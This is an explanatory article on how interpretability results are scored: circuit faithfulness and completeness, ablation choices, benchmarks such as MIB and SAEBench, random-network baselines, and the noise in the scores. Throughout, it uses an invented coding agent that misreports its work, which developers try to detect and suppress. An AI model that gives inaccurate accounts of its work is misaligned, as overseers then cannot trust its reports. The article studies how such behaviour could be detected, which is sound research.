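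They therefore added a second criterion, completeness. The circuit and the model should still match after the same components have been removed from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the gap

$$\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$$

should be small. Suppose that a model runs two identical mechanisms in parallel and the circuit contains only one of them. The circuit is perfectly faithful, but if we remove that mechanism from both, the circuit stops working and the model carries on.

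There are too many subsets to test them all. When the researchers removed random subsets or whole groups of similar heads, the gaps were small. When they instead picked heads one at a time to maximise the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

Minimality requires that every component $v$ in the circuit does something. For each $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other components such that

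$$\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$$

is large. All the components passed, though the researchers accepted effects as small as 1% of the original logit difference.

A comparison with a simpler circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough. The simpler circuit omitted the backup heads and the two heads that make the right answer less likely. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, slightly smaller than the full circuit's, but it matched the model much less well when the researchers removed random subsets or whole groups of heads.

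This matters to the developer in the invented case who wants to make the coding agent honest by suppressing a feature. If the agent has backup components, suppressing the feature may change its reports very little. The developer can't learn this from a faithfulness score, because the test disables the backups along with everything else outside the circuit.

### The choices inside one faithfulness score

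*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares seven earlier studies of mechanisms and finds that no two used the same ablation method. It then rescores existing circuits, including the one for indirect objects, with different ablation methods.

Researchers first have to decide whether to ablate nodes or edges. If they ablate a node, such as an attention head, every later component receives the altered output. If they ablate an edge, which is the connection between two components, only the component at the receiving end gets the altered output. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes.

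Researchers next choose what to put in place of the original value. Zero is simple but arbitrary, since later components may depend on a head's usual output. An average keeps whatever is constant across the sentences used to compute it. Resampling inserts the value from a different input, which adds information as well as removing it. Miller and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that names which of three sports an athlete plays. The model was right about a third of the time, as if guessing, when they replaced all its components with averages, but never when they resampled from prompts about athletes in other sports.

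A circuit's score also depends on which output is measured. Suppose the logit difference is 3.56 for the full model but only 0.1 for the circuit on every sentence. The circuit still gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, so its accuracy is 100%, but it recovers only 3% of the logit difference.

Finally, researchers can average the logit differences and then compute a percentage, or compute a percentage for each prompt and average those:

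$$\frac{\text{mean}(\text{circuit})}{\text{mean}(\text{model})} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{mean}\!\left(\frac{\text{circuit}}{\text{model}}\right)$$

Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 98%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first, then averaging the results (80% and 1,000%), gives 540%. The second prompt's percentage is so large because the model's logit difference on it is close to zero.

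Miller and colleagues report these effects on the score of the indirect-object circuit:

| Change to the method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using averages | Lower, clearly so only for nodes |
| Ablate at every position in the text, not just those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the averages | Higher |
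| Test sentences that name the subject first, not the indirect object | Higher |
| Average the percentages instead of the logit differences | Much higher |

The version closest to the original claim ablates edges and keeps to the positions the circuit specifies. Its median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average partly because it overshoots on some prompts and falls short on others.

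Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task, so no single method is the correct one. They used a tiny model that other researchers had compiled from a written program, so its mechanism was known. One of its edges carried only the position of each token. Replacing that edge's value with zeros breaks the model, so under zero ablation the edge belongs in the circuit. Resampling the value from another input leaves the positions unchanged, so under resampling the edge doesn't belong. Earlier researchers had built their answer key for zero ablation but used it to grade search methods that resampled, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used a key that fitted resampling, and had every method search for edges, all three methods found exactly the right circuit.

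In the indirect-object task, replacing ablated activations with zeros tests both what makes the model produce a name at all and what determines which name it produces. Replacing them with averages tests only the choice of name. As with TREC's two web tasks, a score from one test can't support a claim about what the other measures.

A circuit's score may not carry over even to similar sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) scores circuits that an automatic method found in GPT-2. One circuit, found using indirect-object sentences with added filler, scored 0.33 on plain sentences with two people, 0.18 on sentences with filler, and −0.18 on sentences with three people. The change of sign is more than a loss of accuracy, although none of the scores is good and the circuit may simply have been a poor one.

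### How a circuit can score 3.48

Many later studies scale faithfulness so that 0 means no better than a model with everything ablated, and 1 means a perfect match:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the measured output, usually a logit difference, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. The score can exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) reported a circuit that scored 3.48.

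One study used sentences that lead readers to a wrong first reading. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, which makes "the bill" the object of "signed", or with "was", which makes it the subject of a new clause. The researchers looked for SAE features in a small model, Pythia-70m, that made one continuation or the other more likely. Their circuit for this type of sentence had 65 features.

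The model's preference is the net result of features that push in opposite directions. Suppose, for illustration, that some features add 10 to the logit difference in favour of "was" and others subtract 8, leaving a net effect of 2. A circuit whose features add 8 and subtract only 1 has a net effect of 7, so its faithfulness is 7 divided by 2, or 3.5.

Hanna and Mueller think that something like this happened and that their circuit left out many features that favour the comma. When they included features with smaller effects, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features, too many to label by hand. Their formula also averages a ratio over sentences, so a few sentences with small denominators may have inflated the result.

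A score of 3.48 is therefore a sign of missing parts, just like the 0.20 that their circuit for another type of sentence received. They claimed only that the features they had interpreted influence the model's reading, not that they had found the whole mechanism, and they tested this claim separately on about 16,000 further sentences. Changing those features reversed the model's preference, while changing random features had no effect. This is good evidence for their claim despite the bad faithfulness score.

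The same cancellation can also produce a score near 1. A circuit that leaves out equal amounts of both kinds of feature has the right net effect but still omits much of the mechanism.

### Scores that cover every circuit size

Most search methods rank a model's edges by importance and keep those above a threshold. A lower threshold gives a larger circuit, so a method's faithfulness depends on where the researchers stop. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, avoid this choice by measuring faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If $C_k$ is the circuit containing a share $k$ of the edges, their two scores are

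$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve. It rewards methods that find components that help the model do the task, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a perfect match, so 0 is the best score. It also penalises circuits that leave out components that hurt performance on the task. A circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48 would improve a method's CPR and worsen its CMD. Mueller and colleagues separated the two metrics because earlier studies had often mixed up the aims behind them.

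Search researchers solved a similar problem with average precision. Precision depends on how far down the list a searcher reads, so researchers compute it at the rank of each relevant document and take the mean. If the three relevant documents in a collection rank 1st, 3rd and 6th, the precisions at those ranks are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and average precision is 0.72. Like CPR and CMD, average precision describes a whole ranking and lets researchers compare systems without agreeing on a cut-off.

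Average precision depends heavily on the top of the list, which is the part people read. CMD gives equal weight to each extra percent of the edges. People can usually study only the smallest circuits, but circuits with up to 1% of the edges cover only a hundredth of the range of circuit sizes, while those with at least half of the edges cover half of it.

Suppose a method's circuits recover none of the model's behaviour until they contain 2% of its edges, and match the model perfectly from then on. The method's CMD would be about 0.014. It would rank first on the indirect-object task in GPT-2, where the best method in the benchmark scored 0.02 and random circuits scored 0.75. But someone who used it to study a circuit with 1% of the edges would learn nothing about the behaviour.

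Both scores also average over prompts, which hides the variation that Miller and colleagues found. They suit a researcher choosing a method, but someone relying on a particular circuit needs to know how faithful that circuit is at the size they will use, and how much its faithfulness varies across prompts.

The benchmark found large differences between methods. The best method overall uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect, which takes much less computation than ablating every edge in turn. On the indirect-object task, its CMD was 0.04 or less in GPT-2 and three newer models. Its worst CMD in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.22, on a set of difficult school science questions, compared with 0.74 for random circuits.

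Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could check which edges each method ranked highly. The method that ablates edges one at a time, which had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2, had an AUROC of only 0.28 in this model, well below chance. The researchers had run this slow method on fewer examples, and it measures each edge separately although edges can interact. The results show that a method's success in reproducing one model's behaviour is weak evidence that it will identify the right parts in another. Because the two scores come from different models, they don't show that a low CMD can accompany the wrong edges in a single model.

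### Hypothesis tests for circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) replaces scores with tests that a circuit can pass or fail. Three of the tests check for properties an ideal circuit would have.

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model on one example after another. If the two are equally good, each should do better about half the time. The researchers allowed a tolerance of ten percentage points:

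$$\left\lvert P(\text{circuit does better}) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rvert < 0.1$$

The independence test removes the circuit and runs the rest of the model. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the remainder's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.

The minimality test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary edges. The researchers added random paths to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded how much the output changed. They repeated this thousands of times to learn the typical effect of removing an irrelevant edge. Removing an edge from the original circuit should have a larger effect than at least 90% of those removals.

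They applied the tests to two circuits in compiled models and four that researchers had found in trained models. The induction circuit continues repeated text, for example by completing "Durs" as "Dursley" after an earlier mention of the name. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable in a program's documentation, and the greater-than circuit makes the model predict a later end year for a war that began in 1973.

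| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the two circuits from GPT-2 small, the largest model in the study, failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

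Failing the equivalence test is less serious than it sounds, because the test measures how often the circuit does better than the model, not by how much. A circuit fails if it is always very slightly worse than the model, but passes if it is far better on half of the examples and far worse on the other half. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weaker evidence than failing it, because a circuit passes unless the data show a difference, and a small sample may not show one. The researchers did not measure how often the tests miss real differences.

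They also ran more lenient tests against random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, probably because even random circuits that large usually lack some edge the task needs. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing an equally large random set of edges from the rest of the model. So the circuits contain important parts of the mechanism, though most fall well short of the ideal.

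Shi and colleagues found that when they disabled components by resampling their activations, disabling the entire model did less damage on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks than disabling the circuit alone. The effect disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit can't by itself establish the circuit's quality.

### Many circuits that pass the same test

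Even if a circuit scores perfectly, a different circuit might score just as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by trying every possible circuit in very small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

One study found 85 circuits that each reproduced a network's answers perfectly. For each circuit, the researchers then looked for ways to read its neurons as logical steps, such as "both inputs are true", that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 536 per circuit, or over 45,000 explanations of a network that computes a single logical function. Most of these explanations contradict one another about which steps the network takes or where it takes them.

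When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation did not always leave only one. A language model is much larger than these networks and does far more things, so we can't infer from these results how many explanations one of its behaviours has.

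These circuits were tested for faithfulness, and a completeness test would probably eliminate many of them. But Méloux and colleagues found the same problem when they used a stricter kind of test, which intervenes on the steps of a proposed algorithm.

### Algorithms that fit any network

In that stricter test, researchers first write down an algorithm that the model might be using, then look for the part of the activations that holds each of its intermediate values. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes an addition example. To compute 17 + 25, a person adds 7 and 5 and carries a one, while 30 + 47 requires no carrying. If researchers have correctly located the carried digit, they can copy that part of the activations from the second problem into the first, and the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

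Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer. For the carried digit, the best result was 65% in Llama 3.1 8B and 44% in a smaller Gemma model. For multiple-choice questions, some results exceeded 90%. When an algorithm passes the test, researchers call it a causal abstraction of the model.

Researchers find the right part of the activations by training a map that separates it from everything else. The map is normally linear, so it can only find directions, as a probe does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without this restriction, some map will make any algorithm for a task fit any network that performs the task, with perfect accuracy. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer's activations still determine the input and can still lead to every output. Roughly, a flexible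 enough map can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the model, by recovering the input, computing the algorithm's answer, and selecting activations that produce that answer.

Such maps can also be trained. Sutter and colleagues took Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do anything useful, and reached 100% accuracy on held-out examples of the indirect-object task. On a simpler task, however, one of three algorithms stayed at around 50% even with a flexible map, which they attribute to the map's limited size.

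With linear maps, accuracy on the indirect-object task came close to perfect only in the trained model. The restriction to linear maps is therefore mostly what separates a real result from an empty one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends this restriction, arguing that which interventions count as evidence should depend on what we want an explanation to do. It also points out that nobody has found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. This is a reasonable defence of current practice, although researchers who search mostly with linear maps are unlikely to find a counterexample. Small recurrent networks do store some sequences non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that larger networks also represent some concepts non-linearly.

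### Interventions that create unnatural activations

All of these tests assume that the model works normally after the intervention. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions often produce activations that never occur naturally. Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates and always lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. If we take the first coordinate from one and the second from the other, we get (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. The researchers prove that, for a natural region of almost any shape, enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside it. They also tested three common methods, including SAEs, on real models and found the effect with all three.

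An unnatural activation created by an intervention is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. It is a problem if it sets off a part of the network that is otherwise inactive. The output may then change exactly as the researchers predicted, but by a route the model never uses without the intervention. The intervention may also change behaviour in situations that the researchers didn't test. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. A result that relies on an unnatural activation may be acceptable evidence that a layer can influence the output, but poor evidence about the steps in between.

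Adding a penalty for unnatural activations when training the map reduced the problem. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, the activations stayed closer to natural ones and the intervention remained just as accurate, so at least in that case its success did not depend on the unnatural part of the activations.

A software library, *reward-lens* (2026), includes a practical check. It records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of a component's normal activations, then computes how far an altered activation $a$ is from them:

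$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

By default, the library flags any activation with $D$ above 2 and treats the result as possibly false if the intervention also had at least 10% of the original effect. This threshold looks too low for the formula. Normally distributed activations with 64 dimensions have a typical distance of about 8, so the check would flag nearly all natural activations too. Researchers who use it should set the threshold from the distances of held-out natural activations. Even then, a flagged result needs a closer look before it is rejected, because a large effect from an unusual activation can still be genuine.

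### When it matters which explanation is right

Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues describe an exchange about distributed alignment search, the usual method for training linear maps. Critics had warned that the method could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. One of its defenders' answers was that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. There is a precedent in physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

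The indirect-object circuit passed a test of this kind. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, a second mention of "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" instead lowered the rate to 0.4%. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. The result also supports every explanation in which repetition matters, whichever heads are involved.

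For the developer who wants to suppress a feature in the coding agent, two rival accounts of the mechanism can both be acceptable if both predict that suppressing the feature will reduce misreports. The developer can check that prediction by comparing the agent's reports with its tool logs. The release committee would need more evidence to conclude that the agent can no longer misreport, because every route to the behaviour would have to be closed. A high faithfulness score for one circuit is not evidence that the circuit is the only one.

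## Comparing a score with chance, random baselines and its own noise

A description that is correct for 90% of texts, or a circuit that recovers 87% of a model's behaviour, is impressive only if a worthless explanation would score much lower. Researchers can check this by scoring worthless explanations, as Shi and colleagues did when they compared circuits with random ones. Deleting and adding labels tests a score's formula, but the whole procedure, including the model and the method, also needs testing.

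Any score should be low for a model that has learned nothing and for a method with an essential part disabled. When researchers use the score to compare two explanations, the difference should be larger than the variation between repeated measurements.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the fish's brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for multiple comparisons. If an analysis tests 10,000 places and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 500 will pass even in a brain with no activity.

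*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An SAE has so many features that some can score well by luck. Suppose the team in the invented case had tried all 65,000 features of an SAE on its 200 transcripts and kept the best one. Even if every feature were meaningless and active on a random half of the transcripts, the best would classify about 65% of the transcripts correctly. The team's feature classifies 175 of the 200 correctly, or 87.5%, so this kind of luck can't explain its score.

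Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the simplest false findings, but it doesn't help when a result is well above chance for a reason unrelated to what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with BERT, an older language model from Google. The researchers trained probes to detect whether a film review was positive or negative, and the probes did much better than guessing at every layer. They also gave the model new random weights 100 times and trained probes on each version. The trained model was not statistically distinguishable from the random ones at any layer.

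A probe can score well on a random network because the network still turns different words into different activations. The probe can learn which activations go with "dreadful" even though the network has learned nothing about reviews. The invented team could check for this by repeating its search on a copy of the agent with random weights. If the copy also has a feature that classifies 87% of the transcripts correctly, the misreports and the honest transcripts probably differ in their wording.

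To turn this comparison into a hypothesis test, researchers apply the same method to $B$ random networks and count how many score at least as high as the real one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks match the real one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible $p$ is 1/21, just under 0.05, so even a test this small can reach the usual threshold for significance.

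Some findings hold up when compared with random baselines. In a second experiment, probes for parts of speech did better on trained BERT than on random versions, but only in the middle layers. A third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small open model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The probes explained about 45% of the variation using only the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model looks up for each token before its first layer. Random layers on top of the trained embeddings reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and clearly better near the end. This suggests that the trained layers add some geographical structure, although the embeddings already contain much of what the probes use.

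The choice of random model therefore depends on the claim. Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters at all, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers add anything. Randomly rotating the activations is a good baseline for claims about single neurons, because it mixes them together, but it is useless for a linear probe, which can rotate its weights to match.

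*The Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work from these requirements. In the hypothetical case, that exemption covers the auditor but not the engineer or the release committee.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same check to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each model. One version had the weights from before training. Two others had random weights of the same average size as the trained ones, and one of these two kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared.

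A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. In the largest model, the AUROCs for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The scores therefore distinguish features from noise, but they don't measure what the model learned. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smaller models. An earlier study of single-layer transformers also found that such scores separated trained and random models well.

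The descriptions of a random model's features may be perfectly accurate. To show why, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that is active on one token has an entropy of 0, and a feature whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random models, entropy was mostly lower and did not rise this way. The random models' features tended to respond to one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe.

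Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, since the noise control also had high entropy. Heap and colleagues' result means that a high average score is poor evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

### What SAEBench measures

Other scores might better distinguish trained models from random ones. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the standard collection of such scores. It combines eight metrics and applies them to over 200 SAEs.

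| Metric | What researchers do | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace activations with the SAE's reconstruction | The model predicts text almost as well as before |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a feature and predict which texts activate it | The predictions are correct |
| Sparse probing | Train a probe on the few features most related to a concept | A few features are enough to detect the concept |
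| RAVEL | Copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to change one fact | The model places Paris in Japan, but still has its people speaking French |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a probe on biased data, then ablate the features related to the bias | The probe relies less on the bias |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Ablate the features related to one class | The probe for that class gets worse and the others don't |
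| Feature absorption | Look for cases that a concept's main feature misses and other features cover | There are few such gaps |
| Unlearning | Suppress features related to dangerous biology | The model loses that knowledge and keeps the rest |

In an appendix, Karvonen and colleagues compare SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on the same model before training, when its weights were random. The trained model's SAEs scored much higher on sparse probing and SCR, but lower on TPP. They scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability, which broadly agrees with Heap and colleagues, although the two studies used different scoring tasks.

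Sparse probing and SCR therefore pass the first check, at least on this model. The sparse probing result is weaker evidence about the SAE than it seems. Probes on the full activations were 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one, so part of the SAEs' advantage must come from the underlying model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against treating the TPP result as a fault in the metric, since TPP measures changes in accuracy and the random model's probes were less accurate to begin with. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that TPP can't be used to tell a trained model from a random one.

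### SAEs with frozen parts

A metric can separate trained models from random ones and still give a high score to a bad method. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by preventing parts of an SAE from learning. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the directions that the features stand for. The researchers built three handicapped versions:

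- The frozen decoder keeps random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder keeps random weights, so training can change only the decoder and the threshold at which each feature becomes active.

If the usual scores reflect what an SAE has learned, these handicapped versions should do far worse than a normal one. But their best scores were close to the normal SAE's: 0.87 against its 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing (the RAVEL test). No single version matched the normal SAE on everything, though, as the results for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B show. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

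| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal editing score averages two parts: whether the edit changed the intended fact and whether it left other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would fail the first part and pass the second, scoring about 0.5. The SAE with a frozen decoder beats that baseline by only about a quarter as much as the normal SAE does, so the test does detect the handicap.

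The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to it, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves room for a lot of learning. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to 0.31, sparse probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. The results at 0.95 are better evidence for their argument than the headline figure.

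For the invented feature, the most relevant comparison is an SAE with a frozen random encoder, because the team's label is a claim about when the feature is active. Guessing gets 0.5 on sparse probing, so the random-encoder SAE gets about 60% of the normal SAE's advantage over guessing. About 30% of its features also had interpretability scores above 0.7. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by luck. In SAEBench, the best single numbers in the raw activations scored 0.65 at the same layer of the same model, slightly more than the random encoder.

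Training an SAE on too little data is another way to handicap it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million tokens with full versions trained on 500 million. Reconstruction and sparse probing scores were close, and automated interpretability scores were sometimes higher with less data. But in one type of SAE, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched a feature of the full version, and 29% did with 50 million tokens. Two SAEs can therefore get similar scores while containing mostly different features, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on one particular feature.

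### Good reconstruction without the right features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from features of their own. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them, in varying amounts, to make each activation. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number active at a time. They measured reconstruction by explained variance,

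$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $x$ is an activation, $\hat{x}$ the SAE's reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ the average activation.

In the more realistic version of the test, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. With the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can ignore most of the others without lowering its score much. This is a problem for the release committee, which needs the SAE to find rare features.

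The exception was the TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features for each activation, while the other types let the number vary. TopK recovered 43% of the features in the realistic version and 99.9% in an easier version where all features were equally common. In the easier version, the other types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, one of these types, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned feature.

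TopK succeeded on the easier task, so the task was solvable and we can't blame the data for the other SAEs' poor results. But on Gemma's activations, TopK's handicapped versions again scored close to the normal one, so its success on the easier task isn't a reason to trust it on real models. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the scores rather than a verdict against SAEs, and recommend that anyone who proposes a new type of SAE compare it with these baselines.

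### The minimum reliable difference

The last check concerns noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six metrics: five from the table above and sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Chanin first evaluated the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed, which controls choices such as which examples or features the evaluation samples. Any variation in the SAE's scores was therefore noise.

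If repeated scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. With only five runs, $s$ is itself uncertain, so Chanin multiplies by 2.776, the value from the $t$-distribution for 95% confidence, instead of the usual 1.96:

$$\text{minimum reliable difference} = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For sparse probing with a single feature, $s$ was 0.009, so the minimum reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.009, or about 0.035. If one SAE scores 0.72 and another 0.74, a single run of each isn't enough to tell which is better.

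| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The 0.03 gap in sparse probing scores between the normal SAE and the frozen decoder is below this limit. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs of each, which would lower the limit to about 0.02. But their scores for the normal SAE had a standard deviation of 0.026, nearly three times Chanin's, and they found no significant difference. On this evidence, sparse probing can't distinguish an SAE with learned directions from one with random directions.

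Reseeding the evaluation also leaves out the variation from retraining the SAE. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of one type of SAE, three times each, and measured every score at ten points during training. Only seven of the 34 scores differed between versions by clearly more than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including ordinary sparse probing with one feature, a different version scored best in each of the three rounds of training. Retraining also changes the features. Chanin cites a study in which SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds shared only about 30% of their features, so the 29% match that Ghosh and colleagues found with a tenth of the data may be close to the most one could expect.

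### When a real difference is too small

A difference between two scores can exceed the noise and still have little practical value. At a later layer of Gemma, Korznikov and colleagues measured a causal editing score of 0.512 for the normal SAE and 0.493 for the SAE with a frozen decoder. The difference was statistically significant, but an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, so neither SAE was of much use for editing at that layer.

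The normal SAE scored significantly better than a handicapped one in 41 of the 60 comparisons on sparse probing and causal editing, but often by only a few hundredths.

Suppose a new type of SAE raises the automated interpretability score from 0.84 to 0.86. The gain is larger than the minimum reliable difference of 0.016, so it is probably real. But it is smaller than the 0.03 gap between a normal SAE and one prevented from learning the right directions. Learning those directions should matter far more than such a small gap implies. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well an SAE does its job, and a gain of 0.02 is weak evidence of important progress.

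### Two metrics that failed

The rest of Chanin's audit tested whether the scores measure quality at all. Scores should generally rise as an SAE trains, but SCR and TPP both fell during training with 500 ablated features. SCR also fell for two of four SAEs with only ten ablated features.

Chanin then trained 35 SAEs, each with room for 4,096 features, on artificial activations with 16,384 known features, many arranged in hierarchies. For each metric, Chanin measured the rank correlation between the SAEs' scores and how closely their directions matched the true ones. A good metric should have a high positive correlation.

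| Metric | Few features | Many features |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, combined concepts (1 and 16) | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10 and 500) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10 and 500) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

TPP with ten features was unrelated to quality. The correlation rose with more features, but it was even higher for features so rare that the SAEs lacked the capacity to represent them, which suggests that TPP was measuring something other than quality.

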